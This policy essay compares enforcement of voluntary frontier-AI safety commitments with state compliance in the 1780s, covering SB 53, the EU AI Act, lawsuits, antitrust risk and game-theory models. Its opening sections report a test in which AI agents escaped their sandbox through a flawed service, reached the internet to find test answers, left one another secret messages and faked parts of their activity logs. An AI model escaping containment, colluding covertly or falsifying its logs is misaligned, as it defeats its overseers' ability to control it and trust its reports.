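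A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

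SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Act defines four kinds of critical incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe, and nobody had died or been hurt. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

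KQED reads that exclusion as covering the test OpenAI was running, which may be too generous to the company. The test measured hacking, and deceiving OpenAI was not part of it. Mission Local reports that investigators later found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow testified before the investigators' report came out in late August. The state would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, so the case for a duty to report is only arguable.

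Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and now want SB 53 strengthened. In September 2026 California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International.

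California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the hack and also has authority over OpenAI through a binding agreement. The company signed it when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, and it required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. OpenAI cannot change this agreement on its own, as it can with its framework. But Bonta had this leverage only because OpenAI needed his approval to restructure, and he has no such agreement with most of its rivals.

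### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. These requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York cannot penalise developers under the Act for anything they did in 2026.

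Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill in the spring of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. That is why the states have moved in one direction, and the resulting laws are easier to obey but add little for a developer that already follows its framework.

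The largest fines are in Europe. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer with worldwide revenue of $30 billion could face a fine of $900 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation in California.

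Developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following a European code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and follow it. A signatory that ignores its framework therefore loses its easiest proof of compliance, although the Commission would fine it for breaching the Act rather than the code. Meta has the same duties but must prove compliance another way.

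The European Commission's power to penalise developers under the EU AI Act has two limits. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Act also applies to models that a company offers in the EU, so a promise about how to run an experiment in San Francisco may fall outside it until the company offers the resulting model in the EU.

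### Deceiving customers and investors

The FTC can act when a company misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a developer advertises that outsiders test every model and then stops the tests without saying so, the advertisement becomes deceptive. The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies that no law had required them to make.

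The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order forbidding the conduct, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching a 2012 order. A safety pledge to the White House is also harder to enforce than a privacy policy, because the FTC would have to show that the pledge was likely to mislead consumers, not just the government.

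The FTC may not want to penalise developers that break their commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the bodies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. He did not include the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. However, state attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building a unit for AI oversight in February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

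Securities law gives investors a stronger claim once a developer sells shares to the public. If the registration statement for the sale contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, buyers can recover their resulting losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a developer sells 50 million shares at $100 each and says in the registration statement that it monitors all its test models. If the price falls to $70 when the public learns that it does not, investors could claim up to $1.5 billion.

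In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says that autonomous abilities could increase the potential for harm, according to a Reuters report that Duball relays. Such warnings protect a company because an investor who has read them will find it hard to complain that it hid the danger. But courts have allowed suits against companies that described a problem as only a possibility after it had already happened, so a developer that knows of an incident cannot safely write that incidents "could" occur.

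Shareholders also have nothing to claim unless the share price falls. If OpenAI had been a public company in July and its shares had risen on the news that its models were so capable at hacking, its shareholders would have had no claim. The SEC can act even when investors have lost nothing, but its early cases over AI were modest. In 2024 two investment firms paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

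### The lawsuits of 2026

The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Duball reports that they filed in San Francisco's Superior Court under California's computer crime law and argued that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

The plaintiffs sued under the computer crime law because it lets the owner of a computer or of data sue for damage or loss, whereas SB 53 gives the victims of a hack no right to sue a developer for breaking its rules. They will therefore have to show that the intrusion caused them damage or loss. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data belonging to Hugging Face's customers. If the court accepts that a developer is liable for its agents' actions as it would be for an employee's, the ruling will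 matter far more to the industry than the damages in this case.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened his own investigation of OpenAI in April, which included ChatGPT's possible role in a shooting at Florida State University. A state can bring such a case regardless of what the company has promised, because the complaint is that its product caused harm.

Public Citizen and other non-profits filed the most ambitious suit on 12 November, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

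An order of that kind would cost developers far more than any fine in the table, but it is unlikely. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under this law has had to show a loss of money or property, which is hard to do when the harm is in the future. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt an industry. If the suit survives long enough, it could still force the companies to hand over internal documents about their safety work.

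None of the plaintiffs in the three actions is asking a court to enforce a voluntary commitment as such. A promise may help them as evidence, for example by showing that the company knew of a danger and how to reduce it. This gives developers an incentive to promise little, since that leaves less evidence of what they knew.

### Why developers cannot easily police one another

Each frontier developer would benefit if its rivals kept their promises, and each has staff who could judge whether they had. The companies could sign a contract that appoints an inspector and sets fines, but American antitrust law makes this risky. It forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and anyone who loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times the loss.

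A 1941 Supreme Court ruling suggests that AI developers could face legal trouble if they jointly penalised those that broke their safety promises. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers, organised a boycott of shops that sold copies of its members' designs. It employed inspectors, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Court ruled against the Guild, partly because it had set itself up as a private government for the trade. The arrangement was suspect because the Guild detected, judged and punished violations, which the AI safety promises provide no means of doing.

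Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court answered that the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is dangerous. White House approval does not give immunity either. In 1940 the Court upheld oil companies' convictions for a price scheme, even though the companies said federal officials had known about it.

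Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Chatbot subscribers sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceXAI, on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement.

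Public statements alone are weak evidence of a conspiracy, since the leaders may each have held the same opinion. But lawyers have reason to worry about conditional promises because of the suit. A chief executive who says "we will pause if the others pause" is announcing terms that a rival could accept. If one did, the subscribers would argue that customers were paying the same price for a slower product.

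Altman is right about much safety work. Developers can publish research, warn one another about security flaws and adopt common testing methods with little legal risk. They face much more risk when they agree to delay a product or to punish a company that refuses to delay its own. The Justice Department can reduce the uncertainty by reviewing a plan in advance and saying whether it would object, although that does not stop private suits. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies allowed to agree on a pause might use that permission to keep out smaller rivals.

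### Two Senate bills and two objections

Congress could remove the difficulty by creating an enforcer, and several members have tried. On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, known as the "kill switch" bill, by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, citing the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Bolt (2026) supports this position in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*.

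Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the same kind of request on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord. His bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would create an AI Safety Board. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and Warner promised to keep pressing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

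The headline of Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, overstates the effect of Paul's objection. An objection to unanimous consent only stops the Senate from passing a bill without debate or a recorded vote. The majority leader can still schedule the bill, and it can pass if sixty senators vote to end debate and a majority then approves it. Rhode Island's refusal of the impost in 1782 was a true veto, because no number of other states could overcome it. Cruz's opposition matters more than Paul's because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the legislation on technology.

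The end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027 is a greater threat to both bills. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it and start from the beginning.

Other proposals would go further. A separate bill from Warner would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A company that did not comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, whereas SB 53 sets a maximum fine. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety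 talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give outside auditors access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, responsible for oversight. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In July, Obernolte followed with the *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI.

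### Federal action against state laws

The June draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would override state laws too. Developers would then face one set of rules, and California's attorney general would lose his main tool. Whether that weakens enforcement depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal office that can fine a company $1 million a day would, on paper, provide stronger enforcement than SB 53, but the draft's audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

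The White House wants less regulation than either draft proposes. In its legislative framework, quoted by Biometric Update, it says that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws against fraud and their laws protecting children and consumers. Florida could then probably still pursue OpenAI over ChatGPT, but California could not enforce OpenAI's own framework.

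The administration has moved against state AI regulation without waiting for Congress. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January memorandum from the attorney general, sets out the work of a special unit and quotes Trump's view that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". On 24 April the department asked to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI argued that the act compels speech, regulates companies in other states, is vague and denies equal protection.

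That suit does not directly threaten SB 53, because Colorado's law concerned discrimination by automated systems. But the argument about compelled speech could also be used against SB 53, which requires companies to publish information. xAI had already used it against a California law on disclosing training data. The trial court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed. The president cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

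### The case for leaving enforcement out

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thinks AI moves too fast. According to Duball, he told reporters in September that the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". If an agency takes two years to write a testing rule, developers may well have stopped building the kind of model it describes by then.

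Trump's reason is that outsiders lack the expertise. He said the models were very complex and that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". Cruz similarly doubts officials' expertise, but his fear of them is stronger. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reports that he called government guidance on AI "something out of Orwell" and mocked the idea that engineers need bureaucrats to build AI responsibly.

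The administration also cites competition. The Justice Department's memorandum treats American dominance in AI as a matter of economic and national security, and many who share this view see China as the rival. If an American developer has to wait three months for approval and a Chinese developer does not, the delay may change who leads in AI without making anyone safer.

Others prefer existing tools. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says that existing law would punish companies that neglect security. NetChoice, a trade group, warned that mandatory audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute sees the Accord as a path to self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", though he writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026)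 that it leaves questions unanswered.

### The case for adding an enforcer

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants the government to review the most powerful systems before release and to be able to block them. In the institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he argues that "just trust the companies" was never a viable policy, and gives the example of Mythos, which can find security flaws that experts missed for decades. His argument counters Sacks's, because a lawsuit can compensate the victims of a hack but can't undo a catastrophe that a model has already helped to cause.

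Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomes the Accord's outside auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to the company's leaders. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants both legal liability and regulation, because developers now make risky decisions and the public bears the harm. Warner told PBS News that the country can make AI safer without losing the race to China (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). He has a point at least about testing and security, since a rule that stops thieves from copying a model's weights also protects the American lead.

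Objections about speed and expertise apply more to an agency that had to design every test, which would probably fall behind, than to other kinds of enforcer. California instead lets developers write the technical rules and penalises them for breaking those rules, which requires far less knowledge. However, a developer can lower its standard before breaking it, as Anthropic's amendment showed. Outside auditors with a public minimum standard would help, and so would staff hired from the laboratories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

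The fear of misused power deserves more weight, because officials who can block a release can also favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Yet the government already used such a power in June 2026, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models without any AI safety statute. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, complained in August of an "unpredictable approach" to oversight. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) criticises the opaque standards officials use to judge whether a model endangers national security.

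A statute could narrow that discretion by defining what triggers a penalty and letting a company appeal to a court. LawAI, a legal think tank, draws this lesson from the episode. It calls the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thinks Congress should not pass it as written. It would accept a similar bill that displaced fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

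## Which conditions of the 1780s hold for AI developers?

Nine conditions shaped how well the states complied with requisitions and the Treaty of Paris. One clearly holds for today's AI developers, five hold in part, and three do not hold.

| Condition | Verdict for AI developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is shared and the cost private | Holds | A developer pays for its own tests, which mostly protect other people |
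| Parties comply only if others do | Partly holds | Developers have tied written promises to their rivals' conduct, but OpenAI paused alone |
| Compliance brings little private benefit | Partly holds | Testing can help sales, while a long delay usually costs them |
| No penalty follows a breach | Partly holds | The 2026 Accord has none, but California and the EU can fine some of the same conduct |
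| Reputation is a weak restraint | Partly holds | Customers and investors can leave, but they see little of what happens inside |
| A single holdout can block reform | Fails | Congress can legislate without any company's consent |
| Outsiders retaliate | Fails so far | No foreign government is known to have punished the United States for a developer's broken promise |
| The parties are able to comply | Partly holds | Developers can afford the measures but cannot guarantee how a model will behave |
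| A breach is easy to measure | Fails | The promises are vague and most of the evidence is inside the company |

### The payment formula for six developers

A state gained by sending Congress another dollar only if s × b + p was at least 1, where b is the dollar's total benefit, s is the payer's share of that benefit, and p is the payer's private benefit. An AI developer might spend the dollar on an outside test of a new model.

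Suppose each dollar spent on safety brings $3 of benefit, and the six signatories of the 2026 Accord share all of it equally. A developer gets back 50 cents for each dollar it spends and needs another 50 cents of private benefit to break even. One of thirteen equal states would have got back only 23 cents, so on these figures six companies should find it easier to cooperate than the states did.

State legislatures in the 1780s answered to citizens who would benefit from the common defence. An AI developer's board answers mainly to shareholders, and most of the people a safer model protects are not among them. If 90% of the benefit goes to the public and the six developers split the rest equally, each gets a sixtieth of the total.

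| Who shares the benefit | Share of each party | Return on $1 if b = 3 | Private benefit needed | Value of b at which a party pays without any private benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thirteen states | 1/13 | $0.23 | $0.77 | 13 |
| Six developers, nothing to the public | 1/6 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 6 |
| Six developers, half to the public | 1/12 | $0.25 | $0.75 | 12 |
| Six developers, 90% to the public | 1/60 | $0.05 | $0.95 | 60 |

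If half the benefit of safety work goes to the public, developers are in almost exactly the same position as the states were. If 90% does, they have much less reason to pay for it. Nobody has measured the public's share, and it must vary a good deal. When a developer stops a model from deleting customers' files, most of the benefit goes to people who pay for the product, and the developer can recover some of it in the price. Nearly all the benefit of stopping a model from helping someone make a pathogen goes to the public.

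Pooling resources does not solve this. Dougherty notes that buying supplies centrally strengthened the states' bargaining position with suppliers, which raised b, but the requisitions still gave no state a reason to contribute. Developers could likewise raise b by sharing test results. If that doubled b from 3 to 6, a developer with a sixtieth of the benefit would get back 10 cents instead of 5 for each dollar it contributed.

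A developer also bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers for it instead of the firm at fault. An accident at one AI company could bring stricter laws for all six.

Penalties and competition add two terms to the formula. Let f be the penalty a developer expects for each dollar it saves by breaking its promise, and let d be the business it loses to rivals for each dollar it spends on keeping it. The developer complies if

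s × b + p + f ≥ 1 + d.

Suppose a test costs $20 million, with 90% of the benefit going to the public, no private benefit and no lost business. The developer would have to expect a penalty of at least $19 million for skipping it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too small. The EU's maximum is $900 million for a developer with $30 billion in revenue. If the AI Act covered the test, that would be enough if the developer saw a just over 2% chance of paying it.

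If every dollar of testing also costs the developer 50 cents in lost business from customers who will not wait, it needs $1.45 in private benefit or expected penalties for testing to be worthwhile, instead of 95 cents. The developer avoids that extra loss if its rivals delay for just as long. A state that paid its quota lost little to its neighbours, so competition gives developers a stronger reason to wait for one another than the states had.

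The private benefit can also grow. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies that publish their model weights worry that, if the government's voluntary review does not clearly include them, customers may turn to "government-approved" closed models. That would reward developers that submit models for review. But the review reportedly restricts access to a model for up to 30 days, even for the developer's own employees, which is a significant drawback for a company that uses its unreleased models in its own work.

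### A race with promises and sanctions

The formula treats each decision separately, while developers watch and react to one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models this as a race of about 100 rounds between two developers for a large prize. In each round a developer can pay to work safely and move forward one step, or work unsafely at no cost and move forward 1.5 steps. A developer that wins by working unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

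The table gives each developer's average payoff per round, calculated with the paper's formulas and main settings, with a 50% chance of disaster for a developer that always works unsafely.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developer works safely | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

The two developers earn 51 each if both work safely and 38.5 each if both work unsafely. But whatever the rival does, a developer earns more by working unsafely. With these settings, unsafe work spreads against the developers' common interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, safe work spreads on its own, and below it, the two developers are better off taking the risk.

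Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that refuses can take risks without punishment. If broken promises also went unpunished, promising would mainly help cheats. A cautious developer works unsafely when it has no agreement, so a careless one earns 38.5 against it. If the careless developer signs and then cheats, the cautious one keeps working safely and the careless one earns 76.2, minus any small deduction for signing.

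A sanction in this model slows the cheat. The stronger sanction cuts its speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, so it falls behind a developer that works safely. A sanction half as large leaves the two level, and the model then produces less safe behaviour in the range where developers need an incentive to work safely. Either the betrayed partner or an outside institution can impose the sanction. If punishing slows the partner as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The paper calls sanctioning "essential" to good outcomes, but favours punishing broken promises over punishing all unsafe work, which discourages risks that are worth taking.

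That preference depends on whose losses count. In the model, a careless developer that causes a disaster loses its own gains but harms no one outside the race. If most of the harm would fall on the public, many risks that suit both developers are not worth taking, and letting a developer opt out is much less attractive. The model also assumes that someone notices the cheating. California's SB 53 partly follows the model's logic by penalising companies that break their own frameworks, but the fines would barely slow a large developer.

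Later work has looked at rewards as well as sanctions. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), a third party arranges a commitment between firms choosing which technology to adopt. Firms pay a fixed cost to join, and the third party can reward those that comply or punish those that do not. A government unwilling to fine developers could still try rewards, such as buying only from those that let auditors in.

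People playing a similar game for money behaved like conditional compliers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. They set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had expected people to play more safely when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

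The opponent's last move mattered more. In the fullest version of the main statistical analysis, which covered 338 participants, the baseline odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had played unsafely. People who fell behind also tended to take more risks, and those who started unsafely tended to continue. The researchers added these analyses after their original hypotheses failed, so the results need to be tested in a second experiment. They fit the clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards when a rival does. However, the participants were individuals playing a short game, and OpenAI's decision to pause without waiting for Anthropic shows that a company does not always copy its rivals.

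### Reputation, holdouts and ability

Madison thought concern for reputation restrained a legislature poorly because so many people shared the blame. An AI company has a well-known chief executive and needs investors. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At that size, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $20 billion, or 20,000 times California's largest fine for one violation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

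But investors can also reward speed. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, weeks after its models had broken into outside systems. Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, so a developer may be hurt badly by a hack that the victim notices but probably not by quietly shortening a test.

No developer can veto reform as Rhode Island did in 1782. But the companies have partly recreated that veto by offering to pause only if several other developers, including Chinese ones, also stop. Any one of those developers can then prevent a pause by continuing its work. A legislature could still order American developers to stop without such an agreement.

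Historians disagree about how much the states were able to pay. Developers can easily afford an audit or a safety team, but some of their promises require more than money. Under the Accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack other systems, and nobody has a reliable way to guarantee that for the most capable models. Unlike a state without coin, a developer can always comply by not running a model it cannot control, but it might then fall behind the frontier.

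### A power that the government has not used

Unlike the Confederation Congress, which wanted to collect taxes but could not, today's Congress can regulate AI developers. It has so far left most of that job to the states and the companies, so the weakness of the federal arrangement is a political choice, and ordinary legislation could end it.

The power to pass a law can influence companies even when it isn't used, because a company may keep a promise to avoid a stricter law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington is considering giving the Accord legal force. Under the Articles, no state had reason to fear that Congress would do anything similar. But the threat works only if companies believe it, and the objections that stopped two AI bills in the Senate in September made it less believable.

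Developers may want to be regulated. OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his June executive order. A developer that would test for longer if its rivals did the same has good reason to ask for a law that binds them all. New York, by contrast, had reason to oppose the impost in 1786 because it would have taken away revenue the state already had.

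*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports this reasoning with a model of two companies, one that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because each would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the standards make that possible. But a weak standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe than having no standard, because the first company cuts its own investment and leaves the second to meet the minimum.

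A developer's support for regulation is also weak evidence that a particular proposal would work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's blueprint, which looks like a list of obligations, "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The blueprint's severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and conditions for selling to the government all depend on other steps coming first.

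Unlike states, companies can also disappear. Inflection signed the White House pledge in July 2023, and Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff the following March. Rhode Island could refuse to pay for years, but it was still there to negotiate with in 1790. A lawsuit can bankrupt a company, which makes the threat of one more serious than anything a state faced. But bankruptcy also limits the threat, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The cost of a multitrillion-dollar disaster would exceed the value of any developer, so liability alone gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

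### One severe failure

Congress could use whatever the states sent. If they paid 40% of the cost of the army's beef, the army got roughly 40% of the beef, and a large payment from Pennsylvania could partly make up for nothing from Georgia. For some AI risks, one developer's precautions cannot make up for another's lack of them in this way.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a sixth has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.5%. If the five careful developers halve their own risk, that chance falls only to 5.2%. If the careless one becomes as careful as the others, it falls to 0.6%. If five of the six companies kept their promises, their compliance rate would be higher than any the states achieved, but nearly all of the danger would remain.

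For this kind of risk, an enforcer should begin with the worst developer, which may never have signed the commitments. The figures also depend on the assumption that careful developers cannot protect anyone from a careless one, which is too pessimistic for some dangers. Better defences against hacking, for example, protect people from every company's models.

The vagueness of AI developers' promises makes it harder to identify which developer is complying least. Congress could measure a state's shortfall in money, but a thorough audit and a hasty one can both satisfy the Accord. Developers that would comply only if their rivals did therefore cannot tell whether to keep complying.

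### Promising conduct to other governments

The comparison so far has likened the White House to Congress asking the states for money. Congress also promised Britain that British merchants could collect their debts, but only state legislatures and courts could keep that promise. A government that made a promise about AI to other governments would similarly depend on the private companies that train the models.

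The United States and China might agree that nobody in either country will train a model above a certain size for a year. If Washington relied on voluntary promises from its developers, one secret training run would put the United States in breach. China could then resume its own training or withhold something else it had promised. American developers that had kept their word would suffer for another developer's violation, much as fur traders suffered for Virginia's treatment of British creditors.

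Under this mapping, retaliation by outsiders becomes a serious possibility, and a single developer could again spoil the agreement, though it could not block a law. Breaches would be harder to detect than in 1786. Carmarthen could list American violations because the states had passed them as public acts, while a foreign government would need inspectors or good intelligence to find a training run. If it could not tell whether others were complying, it might assume the worst and break the agreement first.

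The Constitution solved only part of Congress's old problem. A treaty now ranks above state law, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. An informal understanding between two presidents does not bind companies. The federal government could still act quickly in other ways, as it did when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June. It would be safer to pass the law before making the promise to other governments, an option the Confederation Congress did not have.

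### Why 40% and 53% are not comparable

AI companies averaged 53% in the 2025 study of the White House pledge, and the states paid 40% of requisitions, but these figures don't show that the companies did better. The states' figure is a share of dollars, while the companies' is a share of yes-or-no questions on which the researchers found public evidence. The two are easier to confuse because 53% is, by coincidence, also the figure often given for the soldiers the states supplied.

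The share of questions on which a company earns credit can differ greatly from the share of the cost it has paid. For example, a company might make thirty promises, twenty-nine costing $1 million each and one costing $100 million. If it keeps only the twenty-nine cheaper promises, it scores 97% but spends 22% of what full compliance would cost. If it keeps only the expensive one, it scores 3% but spends 78%. A company can also lose points for work it did but never published, whereas a payment missing from the Treasury's accounts was usually never made.

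Comparing which obligations each group met is more useful and does not require a common unit of measurement. The states paid more readily in indents, which benefited their own citizens, than in coin for France. The companies more often described what their models could do than tested them for every listed risk. Both patterns suggest that private benefit influences compliance.

### Responsible Care

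If these conditions matter, they should also help explain what happened in other industries. The American chemical industry began the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Because people generally did not distinguish one chemical company from another, any firm's improvement also helped its rivals' reputations.

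The trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices but set no pollution limits, so each firm chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel firms but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox add in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an association can impose.

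King and Lenox tested the programme with government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared every facility with others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members in some tests and no faster in any.

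The negative result is tentative, because it was no longer statistically significant when each firm was compared only with its own past, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly. But a later study covering more years, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

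The same two researchers estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that the programme led to 69% fewer accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their model gives members 1.32 such accidents a year per 100 plants with the programme and 4.31 without it.

The size of this effect is doubtful. Members had more accidents than non-members in the raw figures, so the result depends on the correction for the tendency of more dangerous firms to join. The result also passes only a lenient statistical test. A second method gave a reduction of just 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though both methods point to fewer accidents.

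Private benefit explains well why the programme's members kept their promise to prevent accidents but neglected their promise to reduce pollution. A firm that prevents an explosion saves its own plant and lowers its liability and insurance costs, often just by making managers more attentive. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, and several of the chemicals were unregulated, so a firm gained little by releasing less of them.

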